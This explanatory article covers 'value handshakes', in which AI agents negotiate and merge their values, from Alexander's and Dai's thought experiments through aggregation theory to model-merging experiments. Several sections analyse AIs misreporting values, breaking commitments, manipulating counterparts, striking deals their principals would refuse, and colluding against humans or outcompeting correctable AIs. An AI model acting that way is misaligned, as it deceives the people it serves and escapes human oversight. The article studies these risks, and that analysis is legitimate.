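# Value handshakes between AI agents: how autonomous systems might negotiate and merge their values, and what could go wrong

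## What is a value handshake, and why would AI agents want one?

A value handshake is an exchange in which two AI agents disclose their values, compare them, and agree on a joint value set, the goals or rules that both will follow from then on. The idea began as speculation about superintelligences, hypothetical AI systems far more capable than any human. Since 2026, software developers have also used the term for something much more modest, a compatibility check that agents run before they share a task.

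The standard example is a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). Humans build an AI that wants to convert the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one that wants to convert it into thumbtacks. When the two AIs meet, each can predict how a war between them would go, and they agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning and the thumbtack AI 40%. Instead of fighting, they design a single successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix, and both rewrite their own programming to become it.

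Alexander published the essay on 1 April, during Passover, and used both occasions as an excuse to speculate about God. The handshake is one of five ideas in its half-joking argument that superintelligences in different universes would pool their values and become a single being devoted to the moral law. People usually quote the handshake example alone, and it does not depend on the rest of the argument.

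Alexander had already used the phrase in a short story, *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, which he wrote about five years before reposting it in March 2017. In the story, a newly built AI reasons that an older and stronger AI almost certainly exists, and simulates that rival to negotiate the terms of its own surrender. The simulated elder replies that it had the same fear when it woke up, since no AI can know at first that it is the oldest. Two AIs in this position, each unsure which of them is stronger, could both adopt "the vector average of their two previous value systems". Each would exchange a fifty percent chance of annihilation for the near-certain survival of its values, but would also have to promote the other's values.

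The elder's argument holds only if the two value systems are not diametrically opposed. If one AI wanted as many paperclips as possible and the other as few as possible, a 60-40 average of their goals would be a scaled-down version of the stronger AI's goal, so the weaker AI would gain nothing by agreeing to it.

### Two senses of the term

The LessWrong page *Values handshakes* defines the term as "a proposed form of trade between superintelligences" and quotes Alexander's paperclip passage in full. AISafety.info's *What is a "value handshake"?* uses the term more loosely, also applying it when two AIs with incompatible goals divide the universe into territories according to military strength. In Alexander's story, the territorial split is an alternative to a handshake. The narrower usage seems better, because after a partition each AI still pursues only its own goal. Here, "merger" means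 the strong form of handshake, in which both agents adopt one combined goal or hand over to a successor agent that has it.

The engineering sense of the term applies to programs that already exist. An agent here is software built on a language model that carries out tasks for someone, such as comparing products or booking travel. Two agents that have to work together may belong to different companies and follow different instructions. Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)*, an open-source project, gives each agent a machine-readable value declaration called an Alignment Card. The card lists the agent's values, the actions it may take alone, the actions it may never take, and the conditions under which it must ask a human. Before a joint task, a function called the Value Coherence Handshake takes both cards and a description of the task, and returns either a result of "compatible" or a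 list of conflicts. If there are conflicts, the developer can have the agents refer them to the people they work for or negotiate a narrower task.

Neither agent's goals change in this second kind of handshake. The joint value set is whatever both declarations permit, and it lasts for one job. Alexander's AIs, by contrast, give up their old goals permanently. Still, the two procedures have the same parts, and much of what could go wrong with Alexander's version already shows up in the smaller one.

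### Disclose, compare, combine, bind

Each agent first has to disclose what it values. In the thought experiments, it reveals a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes that captures its preferences, including how it trades off risks. Suppose an AI scores one paperclip at 1. If it scores two at 2, it is indifferent between a sure paperclip and a coin flip for two or nothing. If it scores two at only 1.5, it takes the sure one. A working agent instead discloses a value declaration on behalf of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A shopping assistant looking for shoes, for example, has the customer as its principal.

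This step can fail if an agent misreports its values, either by lying to get better terms or by being sincerely wrong about itself. In both cases, its stated values (what it says it values when asked or in its declaration) differ from its revealed preferences (what its choices in concrete situations imply). Mnemom's documentation includes a sample log in which a shopping agent picks a product it scored at 0.85 over a sponsored one it scored at 0.72, and cites its principal's benefit as the reason. If the agent had declared the same value but recommended the sponsored product, its revealed preferences would have contradicted its stated values. Mnemom acknowledges that its handshake "doesn't verify agents hold these values or will act on them".

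Next the agents compare their values to find where they conflict. If they are bargaining, each also works out its disagreement point, which is what it can expect to get if the talks fail. For Alexander's thumbtack AI, that is a 40% chance of winning a war. The main danger at this stage is manipulation, because each agent reads material that the other has written or chosen, and a clever counterpart could design that material to shift the reader's values instead of informing it.

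In the third step, combining, the agents settle on the joint value set. They would normally want a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning that neither agent could do better without making the other worse off. If a paperclip AI holds a mountain of plastic that only a thumbtack AI can use, leaving the plastic idle is not Pareto optimal, because handing it over would help the thumbtack AI without hurting the paperclip AI. But the outcome is optimal only for the agents whose utility functions went into the calculation. A shopping agent and a sales agent could reach a Pareto optimal deal that the shopper would have refused. The risk in this step is that the principals, or others who have to live with the result, haven't consented to it.

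Finally, something must bind both agents to their agreement. Alexander's AIs overwrite themselves, which is binding if both really do it. But an agent could wait for its partner to self-modify and then keep its own goals, gaining an ally without giving anything up. This is the broken commitment, a risk that human treaties share. Software protocols mostly rely on logs that a person or program can inspect afterwards, which can reveal a breach but not prevent one.

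### The case against fighting

Alexander gives several reasons why two superintelligences would rather merge than fight. Either could lose and be wiped out. Both would use resources on weapons that could have gone into paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left weak enough for a third party to destroy, and the loser might have a scorched-earth option, even one that destroys the universe. Alexander adds that if both sides can foresee the result, fighting would only waste a lot of resources to confirm what they already knew.

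Suppose, for example, that war would destroy a tenth of all resources, and that each AI's score is proportional to the share of the universe it controls. If they fight, the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of getting the remaining nine-tenths, which is as good for it as a guaranteed 54% of the universe. The thumbtack AI has a 40% chance, which is as good as a guaranteed 36%. Avoiding war leaves another 10% for them to share, so both do better under any peaceful split that gives the paperclip AI between 54% and 64%.

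A commenter under *The Demiurge's Older Brother* pointed out that the argument depends on the shape of the utility functions. An AI whose score rises in direct proportion to the number of paperclips "would prefer a 50.001% chance of a full universe" to the certainty of half a universe. That is correct, so the first of Alexander's reasons doesn't apply to such an AI. It isn't averse to the risk of annihilation as such and would make a deal only to avoid the waste of fighting, so it has little interest in one if that waste is small. An AI with diminishing returns has a much stronger reason to make a deal. If its score grew with the square root of its share, the paperclip AI in the example above would accept any certain share above about 32% instead of fighting at 60% odds.

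The claim that both sides would foresee the outcome is weaker than it looks. Wars between humans often start because each side knows something about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to hide it. A superintelligence with a secret weapon has the same reason, because revealing the weapon to prove its strength may help the other side defend against it. One proposed solution is for the rival to commit in advance to giving the AI a larger share if an agreed procedure confirms the advantage. That might work, but admitting that there is something to inspect already reveals part of the secret. Better prediction would help only if AIs' ability to predict improved more than their ability to hide information, and nobody has shown that it would.

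### Partition and trade

The AIs could avoid war without merging, by drawing a border. Alexander objects that some resources may be better for making paperclips and others for making thumbtacks, so two separate AIs would have to trade to use each resource for its best purpose, while a merged AI would do so automatically. A merged AI would also present a united front to any third party.

The paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI might have 100 star systems to divide (the figures are again invented). Fifty are rich in metal suited to paperclips, and each can yield 3 units of paperclips or 1 unit of thumbtacks. The other fifty can each yield 1 unit of paperclips or 3 units of thumbtacks. If the AIs divide each type 60-40 and never deal with each other again, the paperclip AI gets 30 systems of each type and makes 90 + 30 = 120 units of paperclips. The thumbtack AI gets 20 of each type and makes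 20 + 60 = 80 units of thumbtacks. A merged AI would use every system for the product it suits and make 150 units of each, more than the two AIs make separately.

Yet ordinary trade produces the same result. After the partition, the paperclip AI can offer its 30 thumbtack-friendly systems for the other's 20 paperclip-friendly ones. It gives up 30 paperclips and gains 60, while the thumbtack AI gives up 20 thumbtacks and gains 90. Both accept, and production is again 150 of each. So efficiency alone is no reason to merge rather than trade. Any advantage of merging must come from making the deal easier to reach or enforce.

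### Dai's argument from cheap coordination

The cryptographer Wei Dai had put the question in those terms a decade before Alexander's essay, in a message to a mailing list about superintelligence. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) considers two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but take on more agency costs, which are losses from managers and employees pursuing their own interests instead of the owners'. Large firms bear agency costs permanently, which is part of the reason human mergers have limits.

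In Dai's view, AIs would face the first set of costs but could avoid the second. They would build a third AI designed to optimise a weighted average of their two utility functions, then transfer all their information and assets to it. The new AI would have no private interests, so there would be no continuing agency costs. Each of the original AIs would have to check only once, during construction, that the new one will pursue the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, since both parties can watch the new one being built from scratch.

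Dai concluded from this that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily, step by step, into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. AIs that could not merge but could modify themselves might all adopt the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done it. Dai saw that this second route could stall once only two blocs remained, because there would be no third party to check them.

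He returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The best-known form of the proposal came from the discussion that followed. In that version, AIs, unlike humans, could either change their utility functions into a compromise in a way each can verify, or jointly build a successor with that compromise and give it control of their resources.

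An example from the same discussion shows why verification matters. Two countries, A and B, both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die to decide the outcome instead. But if A loses the roll, nothing prevents it from invading anyway, so B's chance of being conquered rises from 0.9 to 0.99. B could instead surrender immediately in return for compensation for its one-in-ten chance of survival, but A could then confiscate the compensation. Both bargains fail because they can't be enforced, even though the countries agree on the odds. A completed merger avoids this problem because no separate A remains to break the deal, but until the handover is complete, each party still has something to withhold.

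In 2019, Dai drew two lessons from the argument. The first was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that people should care less about future robots' values than about whether they keep the law, because robots that use law to keep peace among themselves might respect human property under the same law. Dai argued that if AIs can merge, they will not need law to keep peace among themselves, so working to preserve legal institutions for that purpose is likely futile. The second lesson concerns attempts to make AI safe by keeping it correctable, which means letting humans shut it down or change how it works. A correctable AI apparently cannot merge with one that is not correctable, or that is correctable on different terms. If merging helps AIs compete, correctable ones are at a disadvantage.

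Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, starts from similar premises but expects a worse outcome for humans. In a passage quoted in the discussion thread *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, he considers a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that have different utility functions. He expects the superintelligences to cooperate with one another but not with humans, because humans cannot reason reliably about such systems' code. AISafety.info notes that a plan to keep several unaligned AIs in check by setting them against one another might therefore fail if they can make a value handshake instead. It adds that humans could fare better if one of the AIs shares their interests and represents those interests in the bargain.

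### What critics replied

One response to Dai's 2019 post came from economics. When people can bargain without friction, they reach an outcome that nobody can improve for one party without hurting another, a claim for which the economist Ronald Coase is usually cited. Under standard assumptions, such an outcome also maximises some weighted combination of everyone's welfare. So two parties with good enough contracts already behave, from the outside, as if they shared a compromise utility function, as in the star-system example above. Transaction costs keep humans from reaching that result. On this view, merging is one way to lower those costs, and Dai's claim that humans "cannot do this" describes a difference of degree.

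This reply seems right about the outcome, but it weakens Dai's argument less than it first appears to, because his 2008 message was about transaction costs from the start. His supporters now need evidence that AIs could verify and enforce a merger with lower transaction costs than writing and enforcing ordinary contracts would involve. The existence of a compromise utility function is not evidence of that. Another commenter pointed to human precedents, such as parents who raise children with a mixture of both their values, or noble houses that married to avoid damaging conflicts. Dai answered that parents hand over their resources as late as they can, whereas merging AIs would do so as early as they can.

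AIs might also find coordination harder than people do. A program that can copy itself anywhere may find it easy to break an agreement and disappear, whereas a person has only one body and can't easily hide from a court. AIs could also have a wider range of goals and ways of thinking than humans, which would make them less predictable to each other. On the other hand, much human conflict arises because each person wants status, comfort and survival for themselves. An AI that cares only how many paperclips exist, and not who made them, would lack this source of conflict. Hanson called the claim that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into a single system quite implausible, and had argued earlier that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly.

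The objection that has held up best is that an AI may not contain an explicit utility function. Dai's proposal is simplest if each AI has a formula for what it wants, which engineers or the AIs themselves could take out, average with another and put back. But a system can behave as if it maximised something without containing such a formula. Its goals may be spread through the same neural network connections that hold its knowledge and skills. Dai replied that the AIs would not need to write the formula down. They could isolate the part of each network that encodes its goals and optimise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs, although they would probably have to look inside those parts to agree on the weights. If some AIs' goals could not be separated out at all, he expected other AIs, nearly as intelligent and with separable goals, to outcompete them by merging.

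That last step is an argument from competition, and it assumes that such designs exist and lose little by being separable. The language models behind today's agents don't obviously support this assumption, because they are large trained networks that nobody built with a separable values component. The objection that AIs probably won't have explicit utility functions came up again in February 2023 in the thread *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*. If they don't have them, saying that they could merge them is hardly better than saying that humans could merge theirs. Dai offered two ways to extend the argument. AIs that improve themselves may eventually adopt a utility function, or some other stable record of their values, because it protects them against drift and manipulation and makes coordination easier. Even without one, they could negotiate a compromise and jointly build successors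 that hold it.

The first is a prediction about systems that do not exist yet. The second requires much less and is closer to what present-day agents could attempt. But it does not use a weighted average, so the AIs could not rely on Dai's simple test from 2008, which was to check that the new AI optimises the agreed function. They would have to write their compromise in some other form, perhaps as a ranking or a list of rules, and then check that the successor follows it in situations neither had anticipated.

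## How can two sets of values be combined into one?

Dai and Alexander assumed that a successor agent would pursue a weighted average of two utility functions. The usual justification comes from welfare economics. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, John Harsanyi (1955) argued that an impartial observer should rank outcomes for a whole society by a weighted sum of everyone's utility. The same mathematics applies to two AIs, with the successor agent in the observer's place.

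### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem needs three assumptions. Each agent ranks lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, by their expected utility. The combined agent does so too. And whenever both original agents are indifferent between two lotteries, the combined agent is also indifferent, a condition that economists call Pareto indifference. It follows that the combined utility function must have the form

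U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

plus a constant that affects no decision. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later economists supplied several sound ones.

A small example shows why the combined values must be a sum of the original two. Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI both score an empty universe at 0. The paperclip AI scores a certain stock of paperclips at 1 and a certain stock of thumbtacks at 0, and the thumbtack AI does the reverse. Let the combined agent score the empty universe at 0, the paperclips at a and the thumbtacks at b.

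Now take any other outcome, say one that the paperclip AI scores at 0.5 and the thumbtack AI at 0.3. Compare it with a lottery that has a 50% chance of the paperclips, a 30% chance of the thumbtacks and a 20% chance of nothing. The paperclip AI expects 0.5 from this lottery and the thumbtack AI expects 0.3, so both are indifferent between the lottery and the outcome. The combined agent must then be indifferent as well. Since it values the lottery at 0.5a + 0.3b, it has to give the outcome the same score. The argument works for every outcome, and a and b are the merger weights. (If the two scores add up to more than 1, a coin flip between the outcome and nothing halves them, and the argument goes through as before.)

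If the combined agent only has to be indifferent when both original agents are, an agent's weight could be zero or even negative. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that Harsanyi's 1955 paper used only this condition. Positive weights require the combined agent to also prefer an outcome whenever one agent prefers it and the other is indifferent.

Harsanyi presented the result as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that maximises total welfare. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) records that the economist Amartya Sen and others rejected this use of the result. Roughly, they doubted that a score built to describe choices between gambles also measures how well off someone is. Two merging AIs can ignore this objection, because they only need a decision rule that both accept.

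A different criticism, about fairness, does carry over. Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI have equal weights and place the same value on a single indivisible prize. The combined agent would be indifferent between giving the prize to the paperclip AI and flipping a coin for it, but the thumbtack AI would much prefer the coin flip. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists a 1967 article by the economist Peter Diamond among the works that raised this kind of worry. An agent that cares about fair procedure would have to reject the second assumption, that the combined agent maximises expected utility.

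The weights also mean nothing until the agents fix the scale of their scores. *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that an agent's preferences determine its utility function except for the zero point and the unit, much as a temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the paperclip AI multiplied all its scores by ten, it would make the same choices, but its values would count ten times as much in the sum. In the next example, one paperclip and one thumbtack each score 1.

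### Why a 60-40 merger is not a 60-40 split

Whatever maximises a weighted sum is Pareto optimal, as long as both weights are positive. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a paper on training language models for several objectives, relies on the same fact. If some change could raise one score without lowering the other, it would also raise the sum, so the sum could not have been at its maximum. The guarantee fails if one agent's weight is zero, because the successor then has no reason to raise that agent's score, even when doing so wouldn't lower the other's.

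A weighted sum of the two AIs' values doesn't divide resources in proportion to the weights. Suppose region X can make 100 paperclips or 40 thumbtacks, and region Y can make 40 paperclips or 100 thumbtacks. The AIs can split both regions, or merge into a successor that decides how to use them.

| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Split both regions 60-40 | 84 | 56 |
| Maximise a 60-40 weighted sum | 100 | 100 |
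| Split both regions 75-25 | 105 | 35 |
| Maximise a 75-25 weighted sum | 140 | 0 |
| Give paperclips region X and one-eighth of region Y | 105 | 87.5 |

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, paperclips score 60 points in region X and thumbtacks score 16, so the successor chooses paperclips there. In region Y, paperclips score 24 and thumbtacks score 40, so it chooses thumbtacks. Both AIs do better than they would under the 60-40 split.

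The result is the same 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks for every paperclip weight between about 0.286 and 0.714, so bargaining over whether to merge at 30-70 or 70-30 would not change it. Above 0.714, region Y also switches to paperclips. A 75-25 merger therefore makes 140 paperclips and no thumbtacks, whereas a 75-25 split would have given the thumbtack AI 35 thumbtacks. The merger is still Pareto optimal, even though the thumbtack AI holds a quarter of the total weight and gets nothing.

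Merger weights therefore work more like an exchange rate than like shares. At 75-25, the successor will give up as many as three thumbtacks for one paperclip. In region Y, making a paperclip means giving up only 2.5 thumbtacks, so the successor makes paperclips there until the region is used up. Alexander's successor, which pursues the two products "in a 60-40 mix", could be treating those numbers as shares or as an exchange rate, and the two rules have very different consequences.

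Fixed weights also leave each side exposed to later discoveries. Suppose that after a 60-40 merger the successor learns how to make 80 paperclips in region Y instead of 40. Paperclips there now score 48 points against 40 for thumbtacks, so the successor converts the whole region. Output goes from 100 of each to 180 paperclips and no thumbtacks. If both AIs had foreseen this and agreed on its probability, they could have allowed for it when they set the weights, but a discovery that neither had imagined is harder to account for.

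The AIs can fix this by choosing the outcome first. Starting from 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, each eighth of region Y switched from thumbtacks to paperclips adds 5 paperclips and removes 12.5 thumbtacks. Switching one-eighth gives 105 paperclips and 87.5 thumbtacks. This is as good for the paperclip AI as the 75-25 split, and the thumbtack AI gets two and a half times as much as it would under the split. If the AIs instead switched 65% of region Y, they would get 126 paperclips and 35 thumbtacks, and the paperclip AI would get the whole gain over the split. Every point between these two outcomes is Pareto optimal and at least as good for both AIs as the split, so they have to bargain over which one to pick.

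No pair of weights selects only the point 105 and 87.5. At a paperclip weight of exactly 5/7 (the 0.714 above), every point on the line from 100 and 100 to 140 and 0 scores the same, so the successor would need a separate instruction to choose among them. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch listed among the limitations of his work on shared AI systems that weights may select a whole flat stretch of the frontier instead of a single point, and that part of the stretch may leave one party below its disagreement point.

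Critch suggested adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves and each pair of weights picks a single point. Larger adjustments can make the successor disagree with both original AIs. If it maximised a 75-25 sum of the square roots of the two counts, it would make about 110 paperclips and 76 thumbtacks, which looks like a sensible compromise. But if it had to choose between a sure 100 of each product and a coin flip between nothing and 210 of each, it would refuse the coin flip. Both original AIs would take it, since they expect 105 from it. By Harsanyi's theorem, any successor that maximises expected utility without using a weighted sum will sometimes depart from the original AIs' shared judgement about a gamble.

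A plain instruction about region Y avoids that problem. If the region can't be divided, the successor can draw lots, with a one-in-eight chance of using all of it for paperclips. For AIs whose scores rise in direct proportion to output, the lottery is worth exactly as much as dividing the region.

### When the agents disagree about the facts

The discussion so far assumes that both AIs assign the same probabilities to events. Harsanyi's theorem depends on this assumption, which presentations of the theorem often omit. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem fails when the agents use their own subjective probabilities.

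Critch worked out what replaces it, then developed the result with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with two people, Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, while Bob thinks there is a 10% chance of red and a 90% chance of green. Neither cares about the colour for its own sake.

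If Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to the amount, an even split is worth 0.5 of a cake to each. They could instead agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. If Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, each expects 0.9 of a cake. Their expectations add up to 1.8 cakes, which is possible only because they disagree about the color.

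The general rule is that a Pareto optimal plan maximises w_A times Alice's expected utility plus w_B times Bob's, for some choice of starting weights w_A and w_B. Before the cake arrives, Alice's expected utility from a plan is 0.9 times her utility if the cake is red plus 0.1 times her utility if it is green. Bob's is 0.1 times his utility if it is red plus 0.9 times his utility if it is green. Critch and Russell prove the rule on the assumption that the robot can choose at random between whole plans at the start.

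What the robot does with a red cake affects only the red terms in that sum:

0.9 × w_A × (Alice's utility if red) + 0.1 × w_B × (Bob's utility if red)

So when the robot sees a red cake, it should act as if the weights were 0.9w_A and 0.1w_B. If the weights were equal to begin with, they are now 90-10. The same step works for any observation:

new weight ∝ old weight × the probability that agent gave to what was observed

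The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The rule has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but here a person who predicts correctly gains influence over the robot's goal. The robot uses Alice's beliefs to estimate how good an action is for Alice, and Bob's beliefs to estimate how good it is for Bob. Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which the two always assign the same probabilities, so both weights shrink by the same factor and their ratio never changes.

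Small differences in accuracy add up. Suppose one agent assigns 60% probability to each event that occurs and the other assigns 50%. If their weights start equal, they are about 86-14 after ten observations and about 97-3 after twenty.

Fixed weights cannot produce this behaviour. In Critch and Russell's version of the example, half a cake is worth 20 to either person and a whole cake is worth 30, so the bet is worth 27 to each, compared with 20 for an even split. A robot with fixed weights gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is above two-thirds, and then she gets it whatever the colour. If her weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake. No fixed weights give both of them 27. With shifting weights, the robot bets only when the disagreement is large enough. If Alice and Bob had put 60% and 40% on red, the bet would have been worth 18 to each, and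 the robot would have split the cake under the same formula.

Critch does not recommend the rule. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he said the theorem describes what Pareto optimality requires, and added, "I don't think that's how you should do things". A policy of this kind settles a small bet at every step, so a party that agreed to it because of inaccurate beliefs repeatedly loses influence because of them. An AI that predicts the world better than its human partners would therefore gradually take over any policy they shared under this rule. Critch sees a trade-off between fairness and getting everyone to cooperate. The worst use he could imagine was someone applying the formula to people who did not realise what they had signed.

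The theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. If Alice suspects that Bob has already seen the cake, she should move towards his view before betting. Critch proposed that a party in her position might trade some weight for information. Two AIs able to share all their data might have fewer bets to settle than two people, though different starting assumptions could still lead them to different conclusions.

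### Would the loser keep to the bargain?

Alice and Bob both like the bet before the cake arrives, but afterwards one of them has nothing. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) examines this moment in a simulation where an agent crosses a grid. The grid represents a frozen lake and has two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds, while Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the agent slips on one move in five.

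In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. Principal 2 believed such a run had only about a 17% chance (0.8⁸), so by then Principal 1's weight relative to Principal 2's had grown about sixfold. The researchers also ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate what Principal 2, the losing principal, would expect from there on. Its expectations stayed high until the turn and then dropped sharply.

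On slippery ice, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had assigned that failure zero probability, so Principal 1's weight immediately fell to zero. Later evidence could not restore it, because each update multiplies the existing weight. An agent entering such an arrangement would be unwise to assign zero probability to any event.

Desai and colleagues note that parties who foresee low rewards "may be tempted to end cooperation". Agents that have fully merged can't do this, but companies or states that jointly own an AI can, because they still exist separately. Critch and Russell expect their approach to help negotiations only if the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled.

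If Bob could insist on an even split after seeing a red cake, and Alice could do the same after a green one, both would lose the benefit of the bet and drop from 27 to 20. More generally, if the loser can abandon a policy, the policy must always give it at least as much as it could get by leaving, which limits how far the weights can move. So only parties that can make binding commitments in advance can get the full benefit of Critch's rule.

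Differences in patience have a similar effect to differences in belief. Suppose one AI values each year's output at 90% of the previous year's, and the other at 50%. If they merge with equal weights, after five years the patient AI's goals count about 19 times as much as the other's. The successor has to remember when the merger took place, because if it reset to equal weights in year five, it would abandon its own plan. This is why *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives* concludes that the combined agent needs "non-Markovian" rewards, which depend on history as well as the present situation.

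### Rankings and absolute prohibitions

Many agents could not supply a utility function. An agent may know that it prefers one outcome to another but not by how much, and then it can disclose only a ranking.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of merging rankings of three or more options can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once. The method should accept any rankings and return a complete and consistent one. If every agent ranks A above B, the joint ranking should too. No single agent should dictate the result. The joint order of A and B should depend only on how the agents rank those two options, not on how they rank a third.

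A simple points system breaks the last condition. Suppose two AIs rank paperclips, thumbtacks and staples, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. The paperclip AI puts paperclips first, then thumbtacks, then staples. The thumbtack AI puts thumbtacks first, then paperclips, then staples. Paperclips and thumbtacks tie at three points each. If the paperclip AI moves staples above thumbtacks, thumbtacks fall to two points and paperclips win, although neither AI has changed how it ranks paperclips against thumbtacks.

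Arrow's result doesn't apply to weighted sums because utility functions measure how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another. But each agent's scale must stay fixed when options are added. If each AI instead sets its worst available option at 0 and its best at 1, a new best option shrinks the gaps between its other scores, so adding a third option can again change which of the first two has the higher weighted sum.

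Another way out is to accept an incomplete joint ranking that contains only the comparisons on which both agents agree. In the two-region example, this ranking would place 105 paperclips and 87.5 thumbtacks above 105 paperclips and 35 thumbtacks, but it would not rank the first option against 126 paperclips and 35 thumbtacks. The agents may also have gaps in their own preferences. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* builds on work by the economists Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, who represent such an agent by several utility functions. The agent prefers one option to another only when every function ranks it higher. This seems a reasonable model of an AI with unsettled values, but a successor that inherits the gaps still needs a rule for acting when its preferences don't settle a choice.

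Absolute prohibitions cause a different difficulty. Ordinary utility functions can't represent an agent that would never reveal its principal's medical records, whatever it got in return, because they assume that a small enough chance of a bad outcome is always worth accepting for some gain. This assumption is called continuity.

A finite penalty can't guarantee an absolute prohibition, because a large enough gain will outweigh it. Suppose the thumbtack AI is absolutely opposed to using region X, perhaps because something lives there, and the AIs write this into a 60-40 merger as a loss of 1,000 thumbtacks. At 0.4 points per thumbtack, the penalty is 400 points. The region could make 100 paperclips, which at 0.6 points each are worth 60 points, so the successor leaves it alone. If the region could make 700 paperclips, they would be worth 420 points, and the successor would use it.

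*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) shows that a theorem like Harsanyi's holds even without continuity. Values can then be lists of numbers, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary, with the prohibition first. The joint value is still a linear function of the agents' values, but no quantity of paperclips can outweigh the prohibition.

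That is mathematically sound but can be awkward in practice. Nearly every action carries some tiny chance of a violation, and a successor that put minimizing this chance first would sacrifice any amount of output to reduce it from one in a billion to one in two billion. Forbidding specific kinds of action, as value declarations do, is more workable, and software that combines declarations can keep both agents' lists of forbidden actions. Merger weights don't affect these lists, so even the weaker agent has a full veto. This approach fails only if one agent must do what the other must never do, or if the two lists together leave nothing useful to do.

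### Averaging the networks themselves

Today's AI systems are neural networks, which can be merged without using a utility function. A trained network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of numbers called parameters. If two networks have the same layout, an engineer can average their corresponding parameters and run the resulting network.

*Rewarded soups* (2023) combined conflicting goals by training copies of a model on different rewards and then interpolating between their parameters. Users can change the balance between the goals by adjusting the proportions, without retraining. The paper reported that this approach efficiently produced Pareto-optimal trade-offs on several large-scale tasks.

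Averaging two networks' parameters differs from averaging their utility functions, though. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters in a complicated, non-linear way, so no theorem guarantees that the averaged network's goals will be a compromise between those of the original two. This has to be tested experimentally, and recent results are mixed.

Model merging works best when the models are closely related. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) notes that the models being merged are typically fine-tuned versions of one base model, each given extra training from the same starting point. In its experiments, merging a base model with a version trained to follow instructions consistently produced some mixtures that were more accurate than either original.

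Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. They then merged neighbouring versions, such as those with helpfulness weights of 0.2 and 0.4, and compared the result with a model trained directly at 0.3. Across both qualities, the merged models' scores differed from those of the directly trained models by 1.14 points on average, compared with 1.69 for the nearest existing unmerged model. Merging helped, but it did not reliably reproduce direct training, and the helpfulness gap was large at a target weight of 0.9. The test used one training run per setting and only midpoint merges. It was also an easy case, since the merged models had been trained with similar weights.

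Some values hardly need a compromise. In the same study, human ratings for helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in under 3% of comparisons, and training improved both qualities at every weight. Ratings for helpfulness and brevity disagreed in 77% of comparisons, and in the main test no weight improved both. Two agents could therefore avoid a needless negotiation by first measuring how often their values conflict. But the rate of disagreement failed to predict the results of training on data that an AI had labelled, where long and repetitive answers distorted the scores.

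Averaging can fail badly when the networks share less training. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained two controllers for a simulated running robot, each to score well with a different simulated teacher. The teachers were similar, with one weighting the two components of the reward 60-40 and the other 40-60. Both controllers started from the same initial parameters. An 80-20 average of the controllers, in either direction, earned about 2,330 to 2,430 points from the first teacher and about 1,490 to 1,550 from the second. The even average earned only 820 and 498.

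Both teachers would therefore prefer either lopsided mixture to the even one, so the even one is not Pareto optimal. Adikari and colleagues suggest that averaging works only when training has left both networks in a connected region of parameter space where the points between them also perform well. Fine-tuned copies of one large model often meet this condition, but separately trained controllers may not. Averaging would be even less likely to work for two AIs from different builders. Their networks may have different layouts, and even if the layouts match, the thousandth parameter of one need not do the same job as the thousandth parameter of the other.

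Researchers have tried to make averaging more reliable by keeping the models more similar during training. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) proposes training a specialist model for each objective and merging the models every few steps instead of once at the end. *Merge and Guide* (2025) finds that models trained on a single reward are not always the best ones to merge, and that training each model on a blend of rewards is more stable. Both methods require control over the training of all the models from early on, which a single developer has but two independent agents that meet after training do not.

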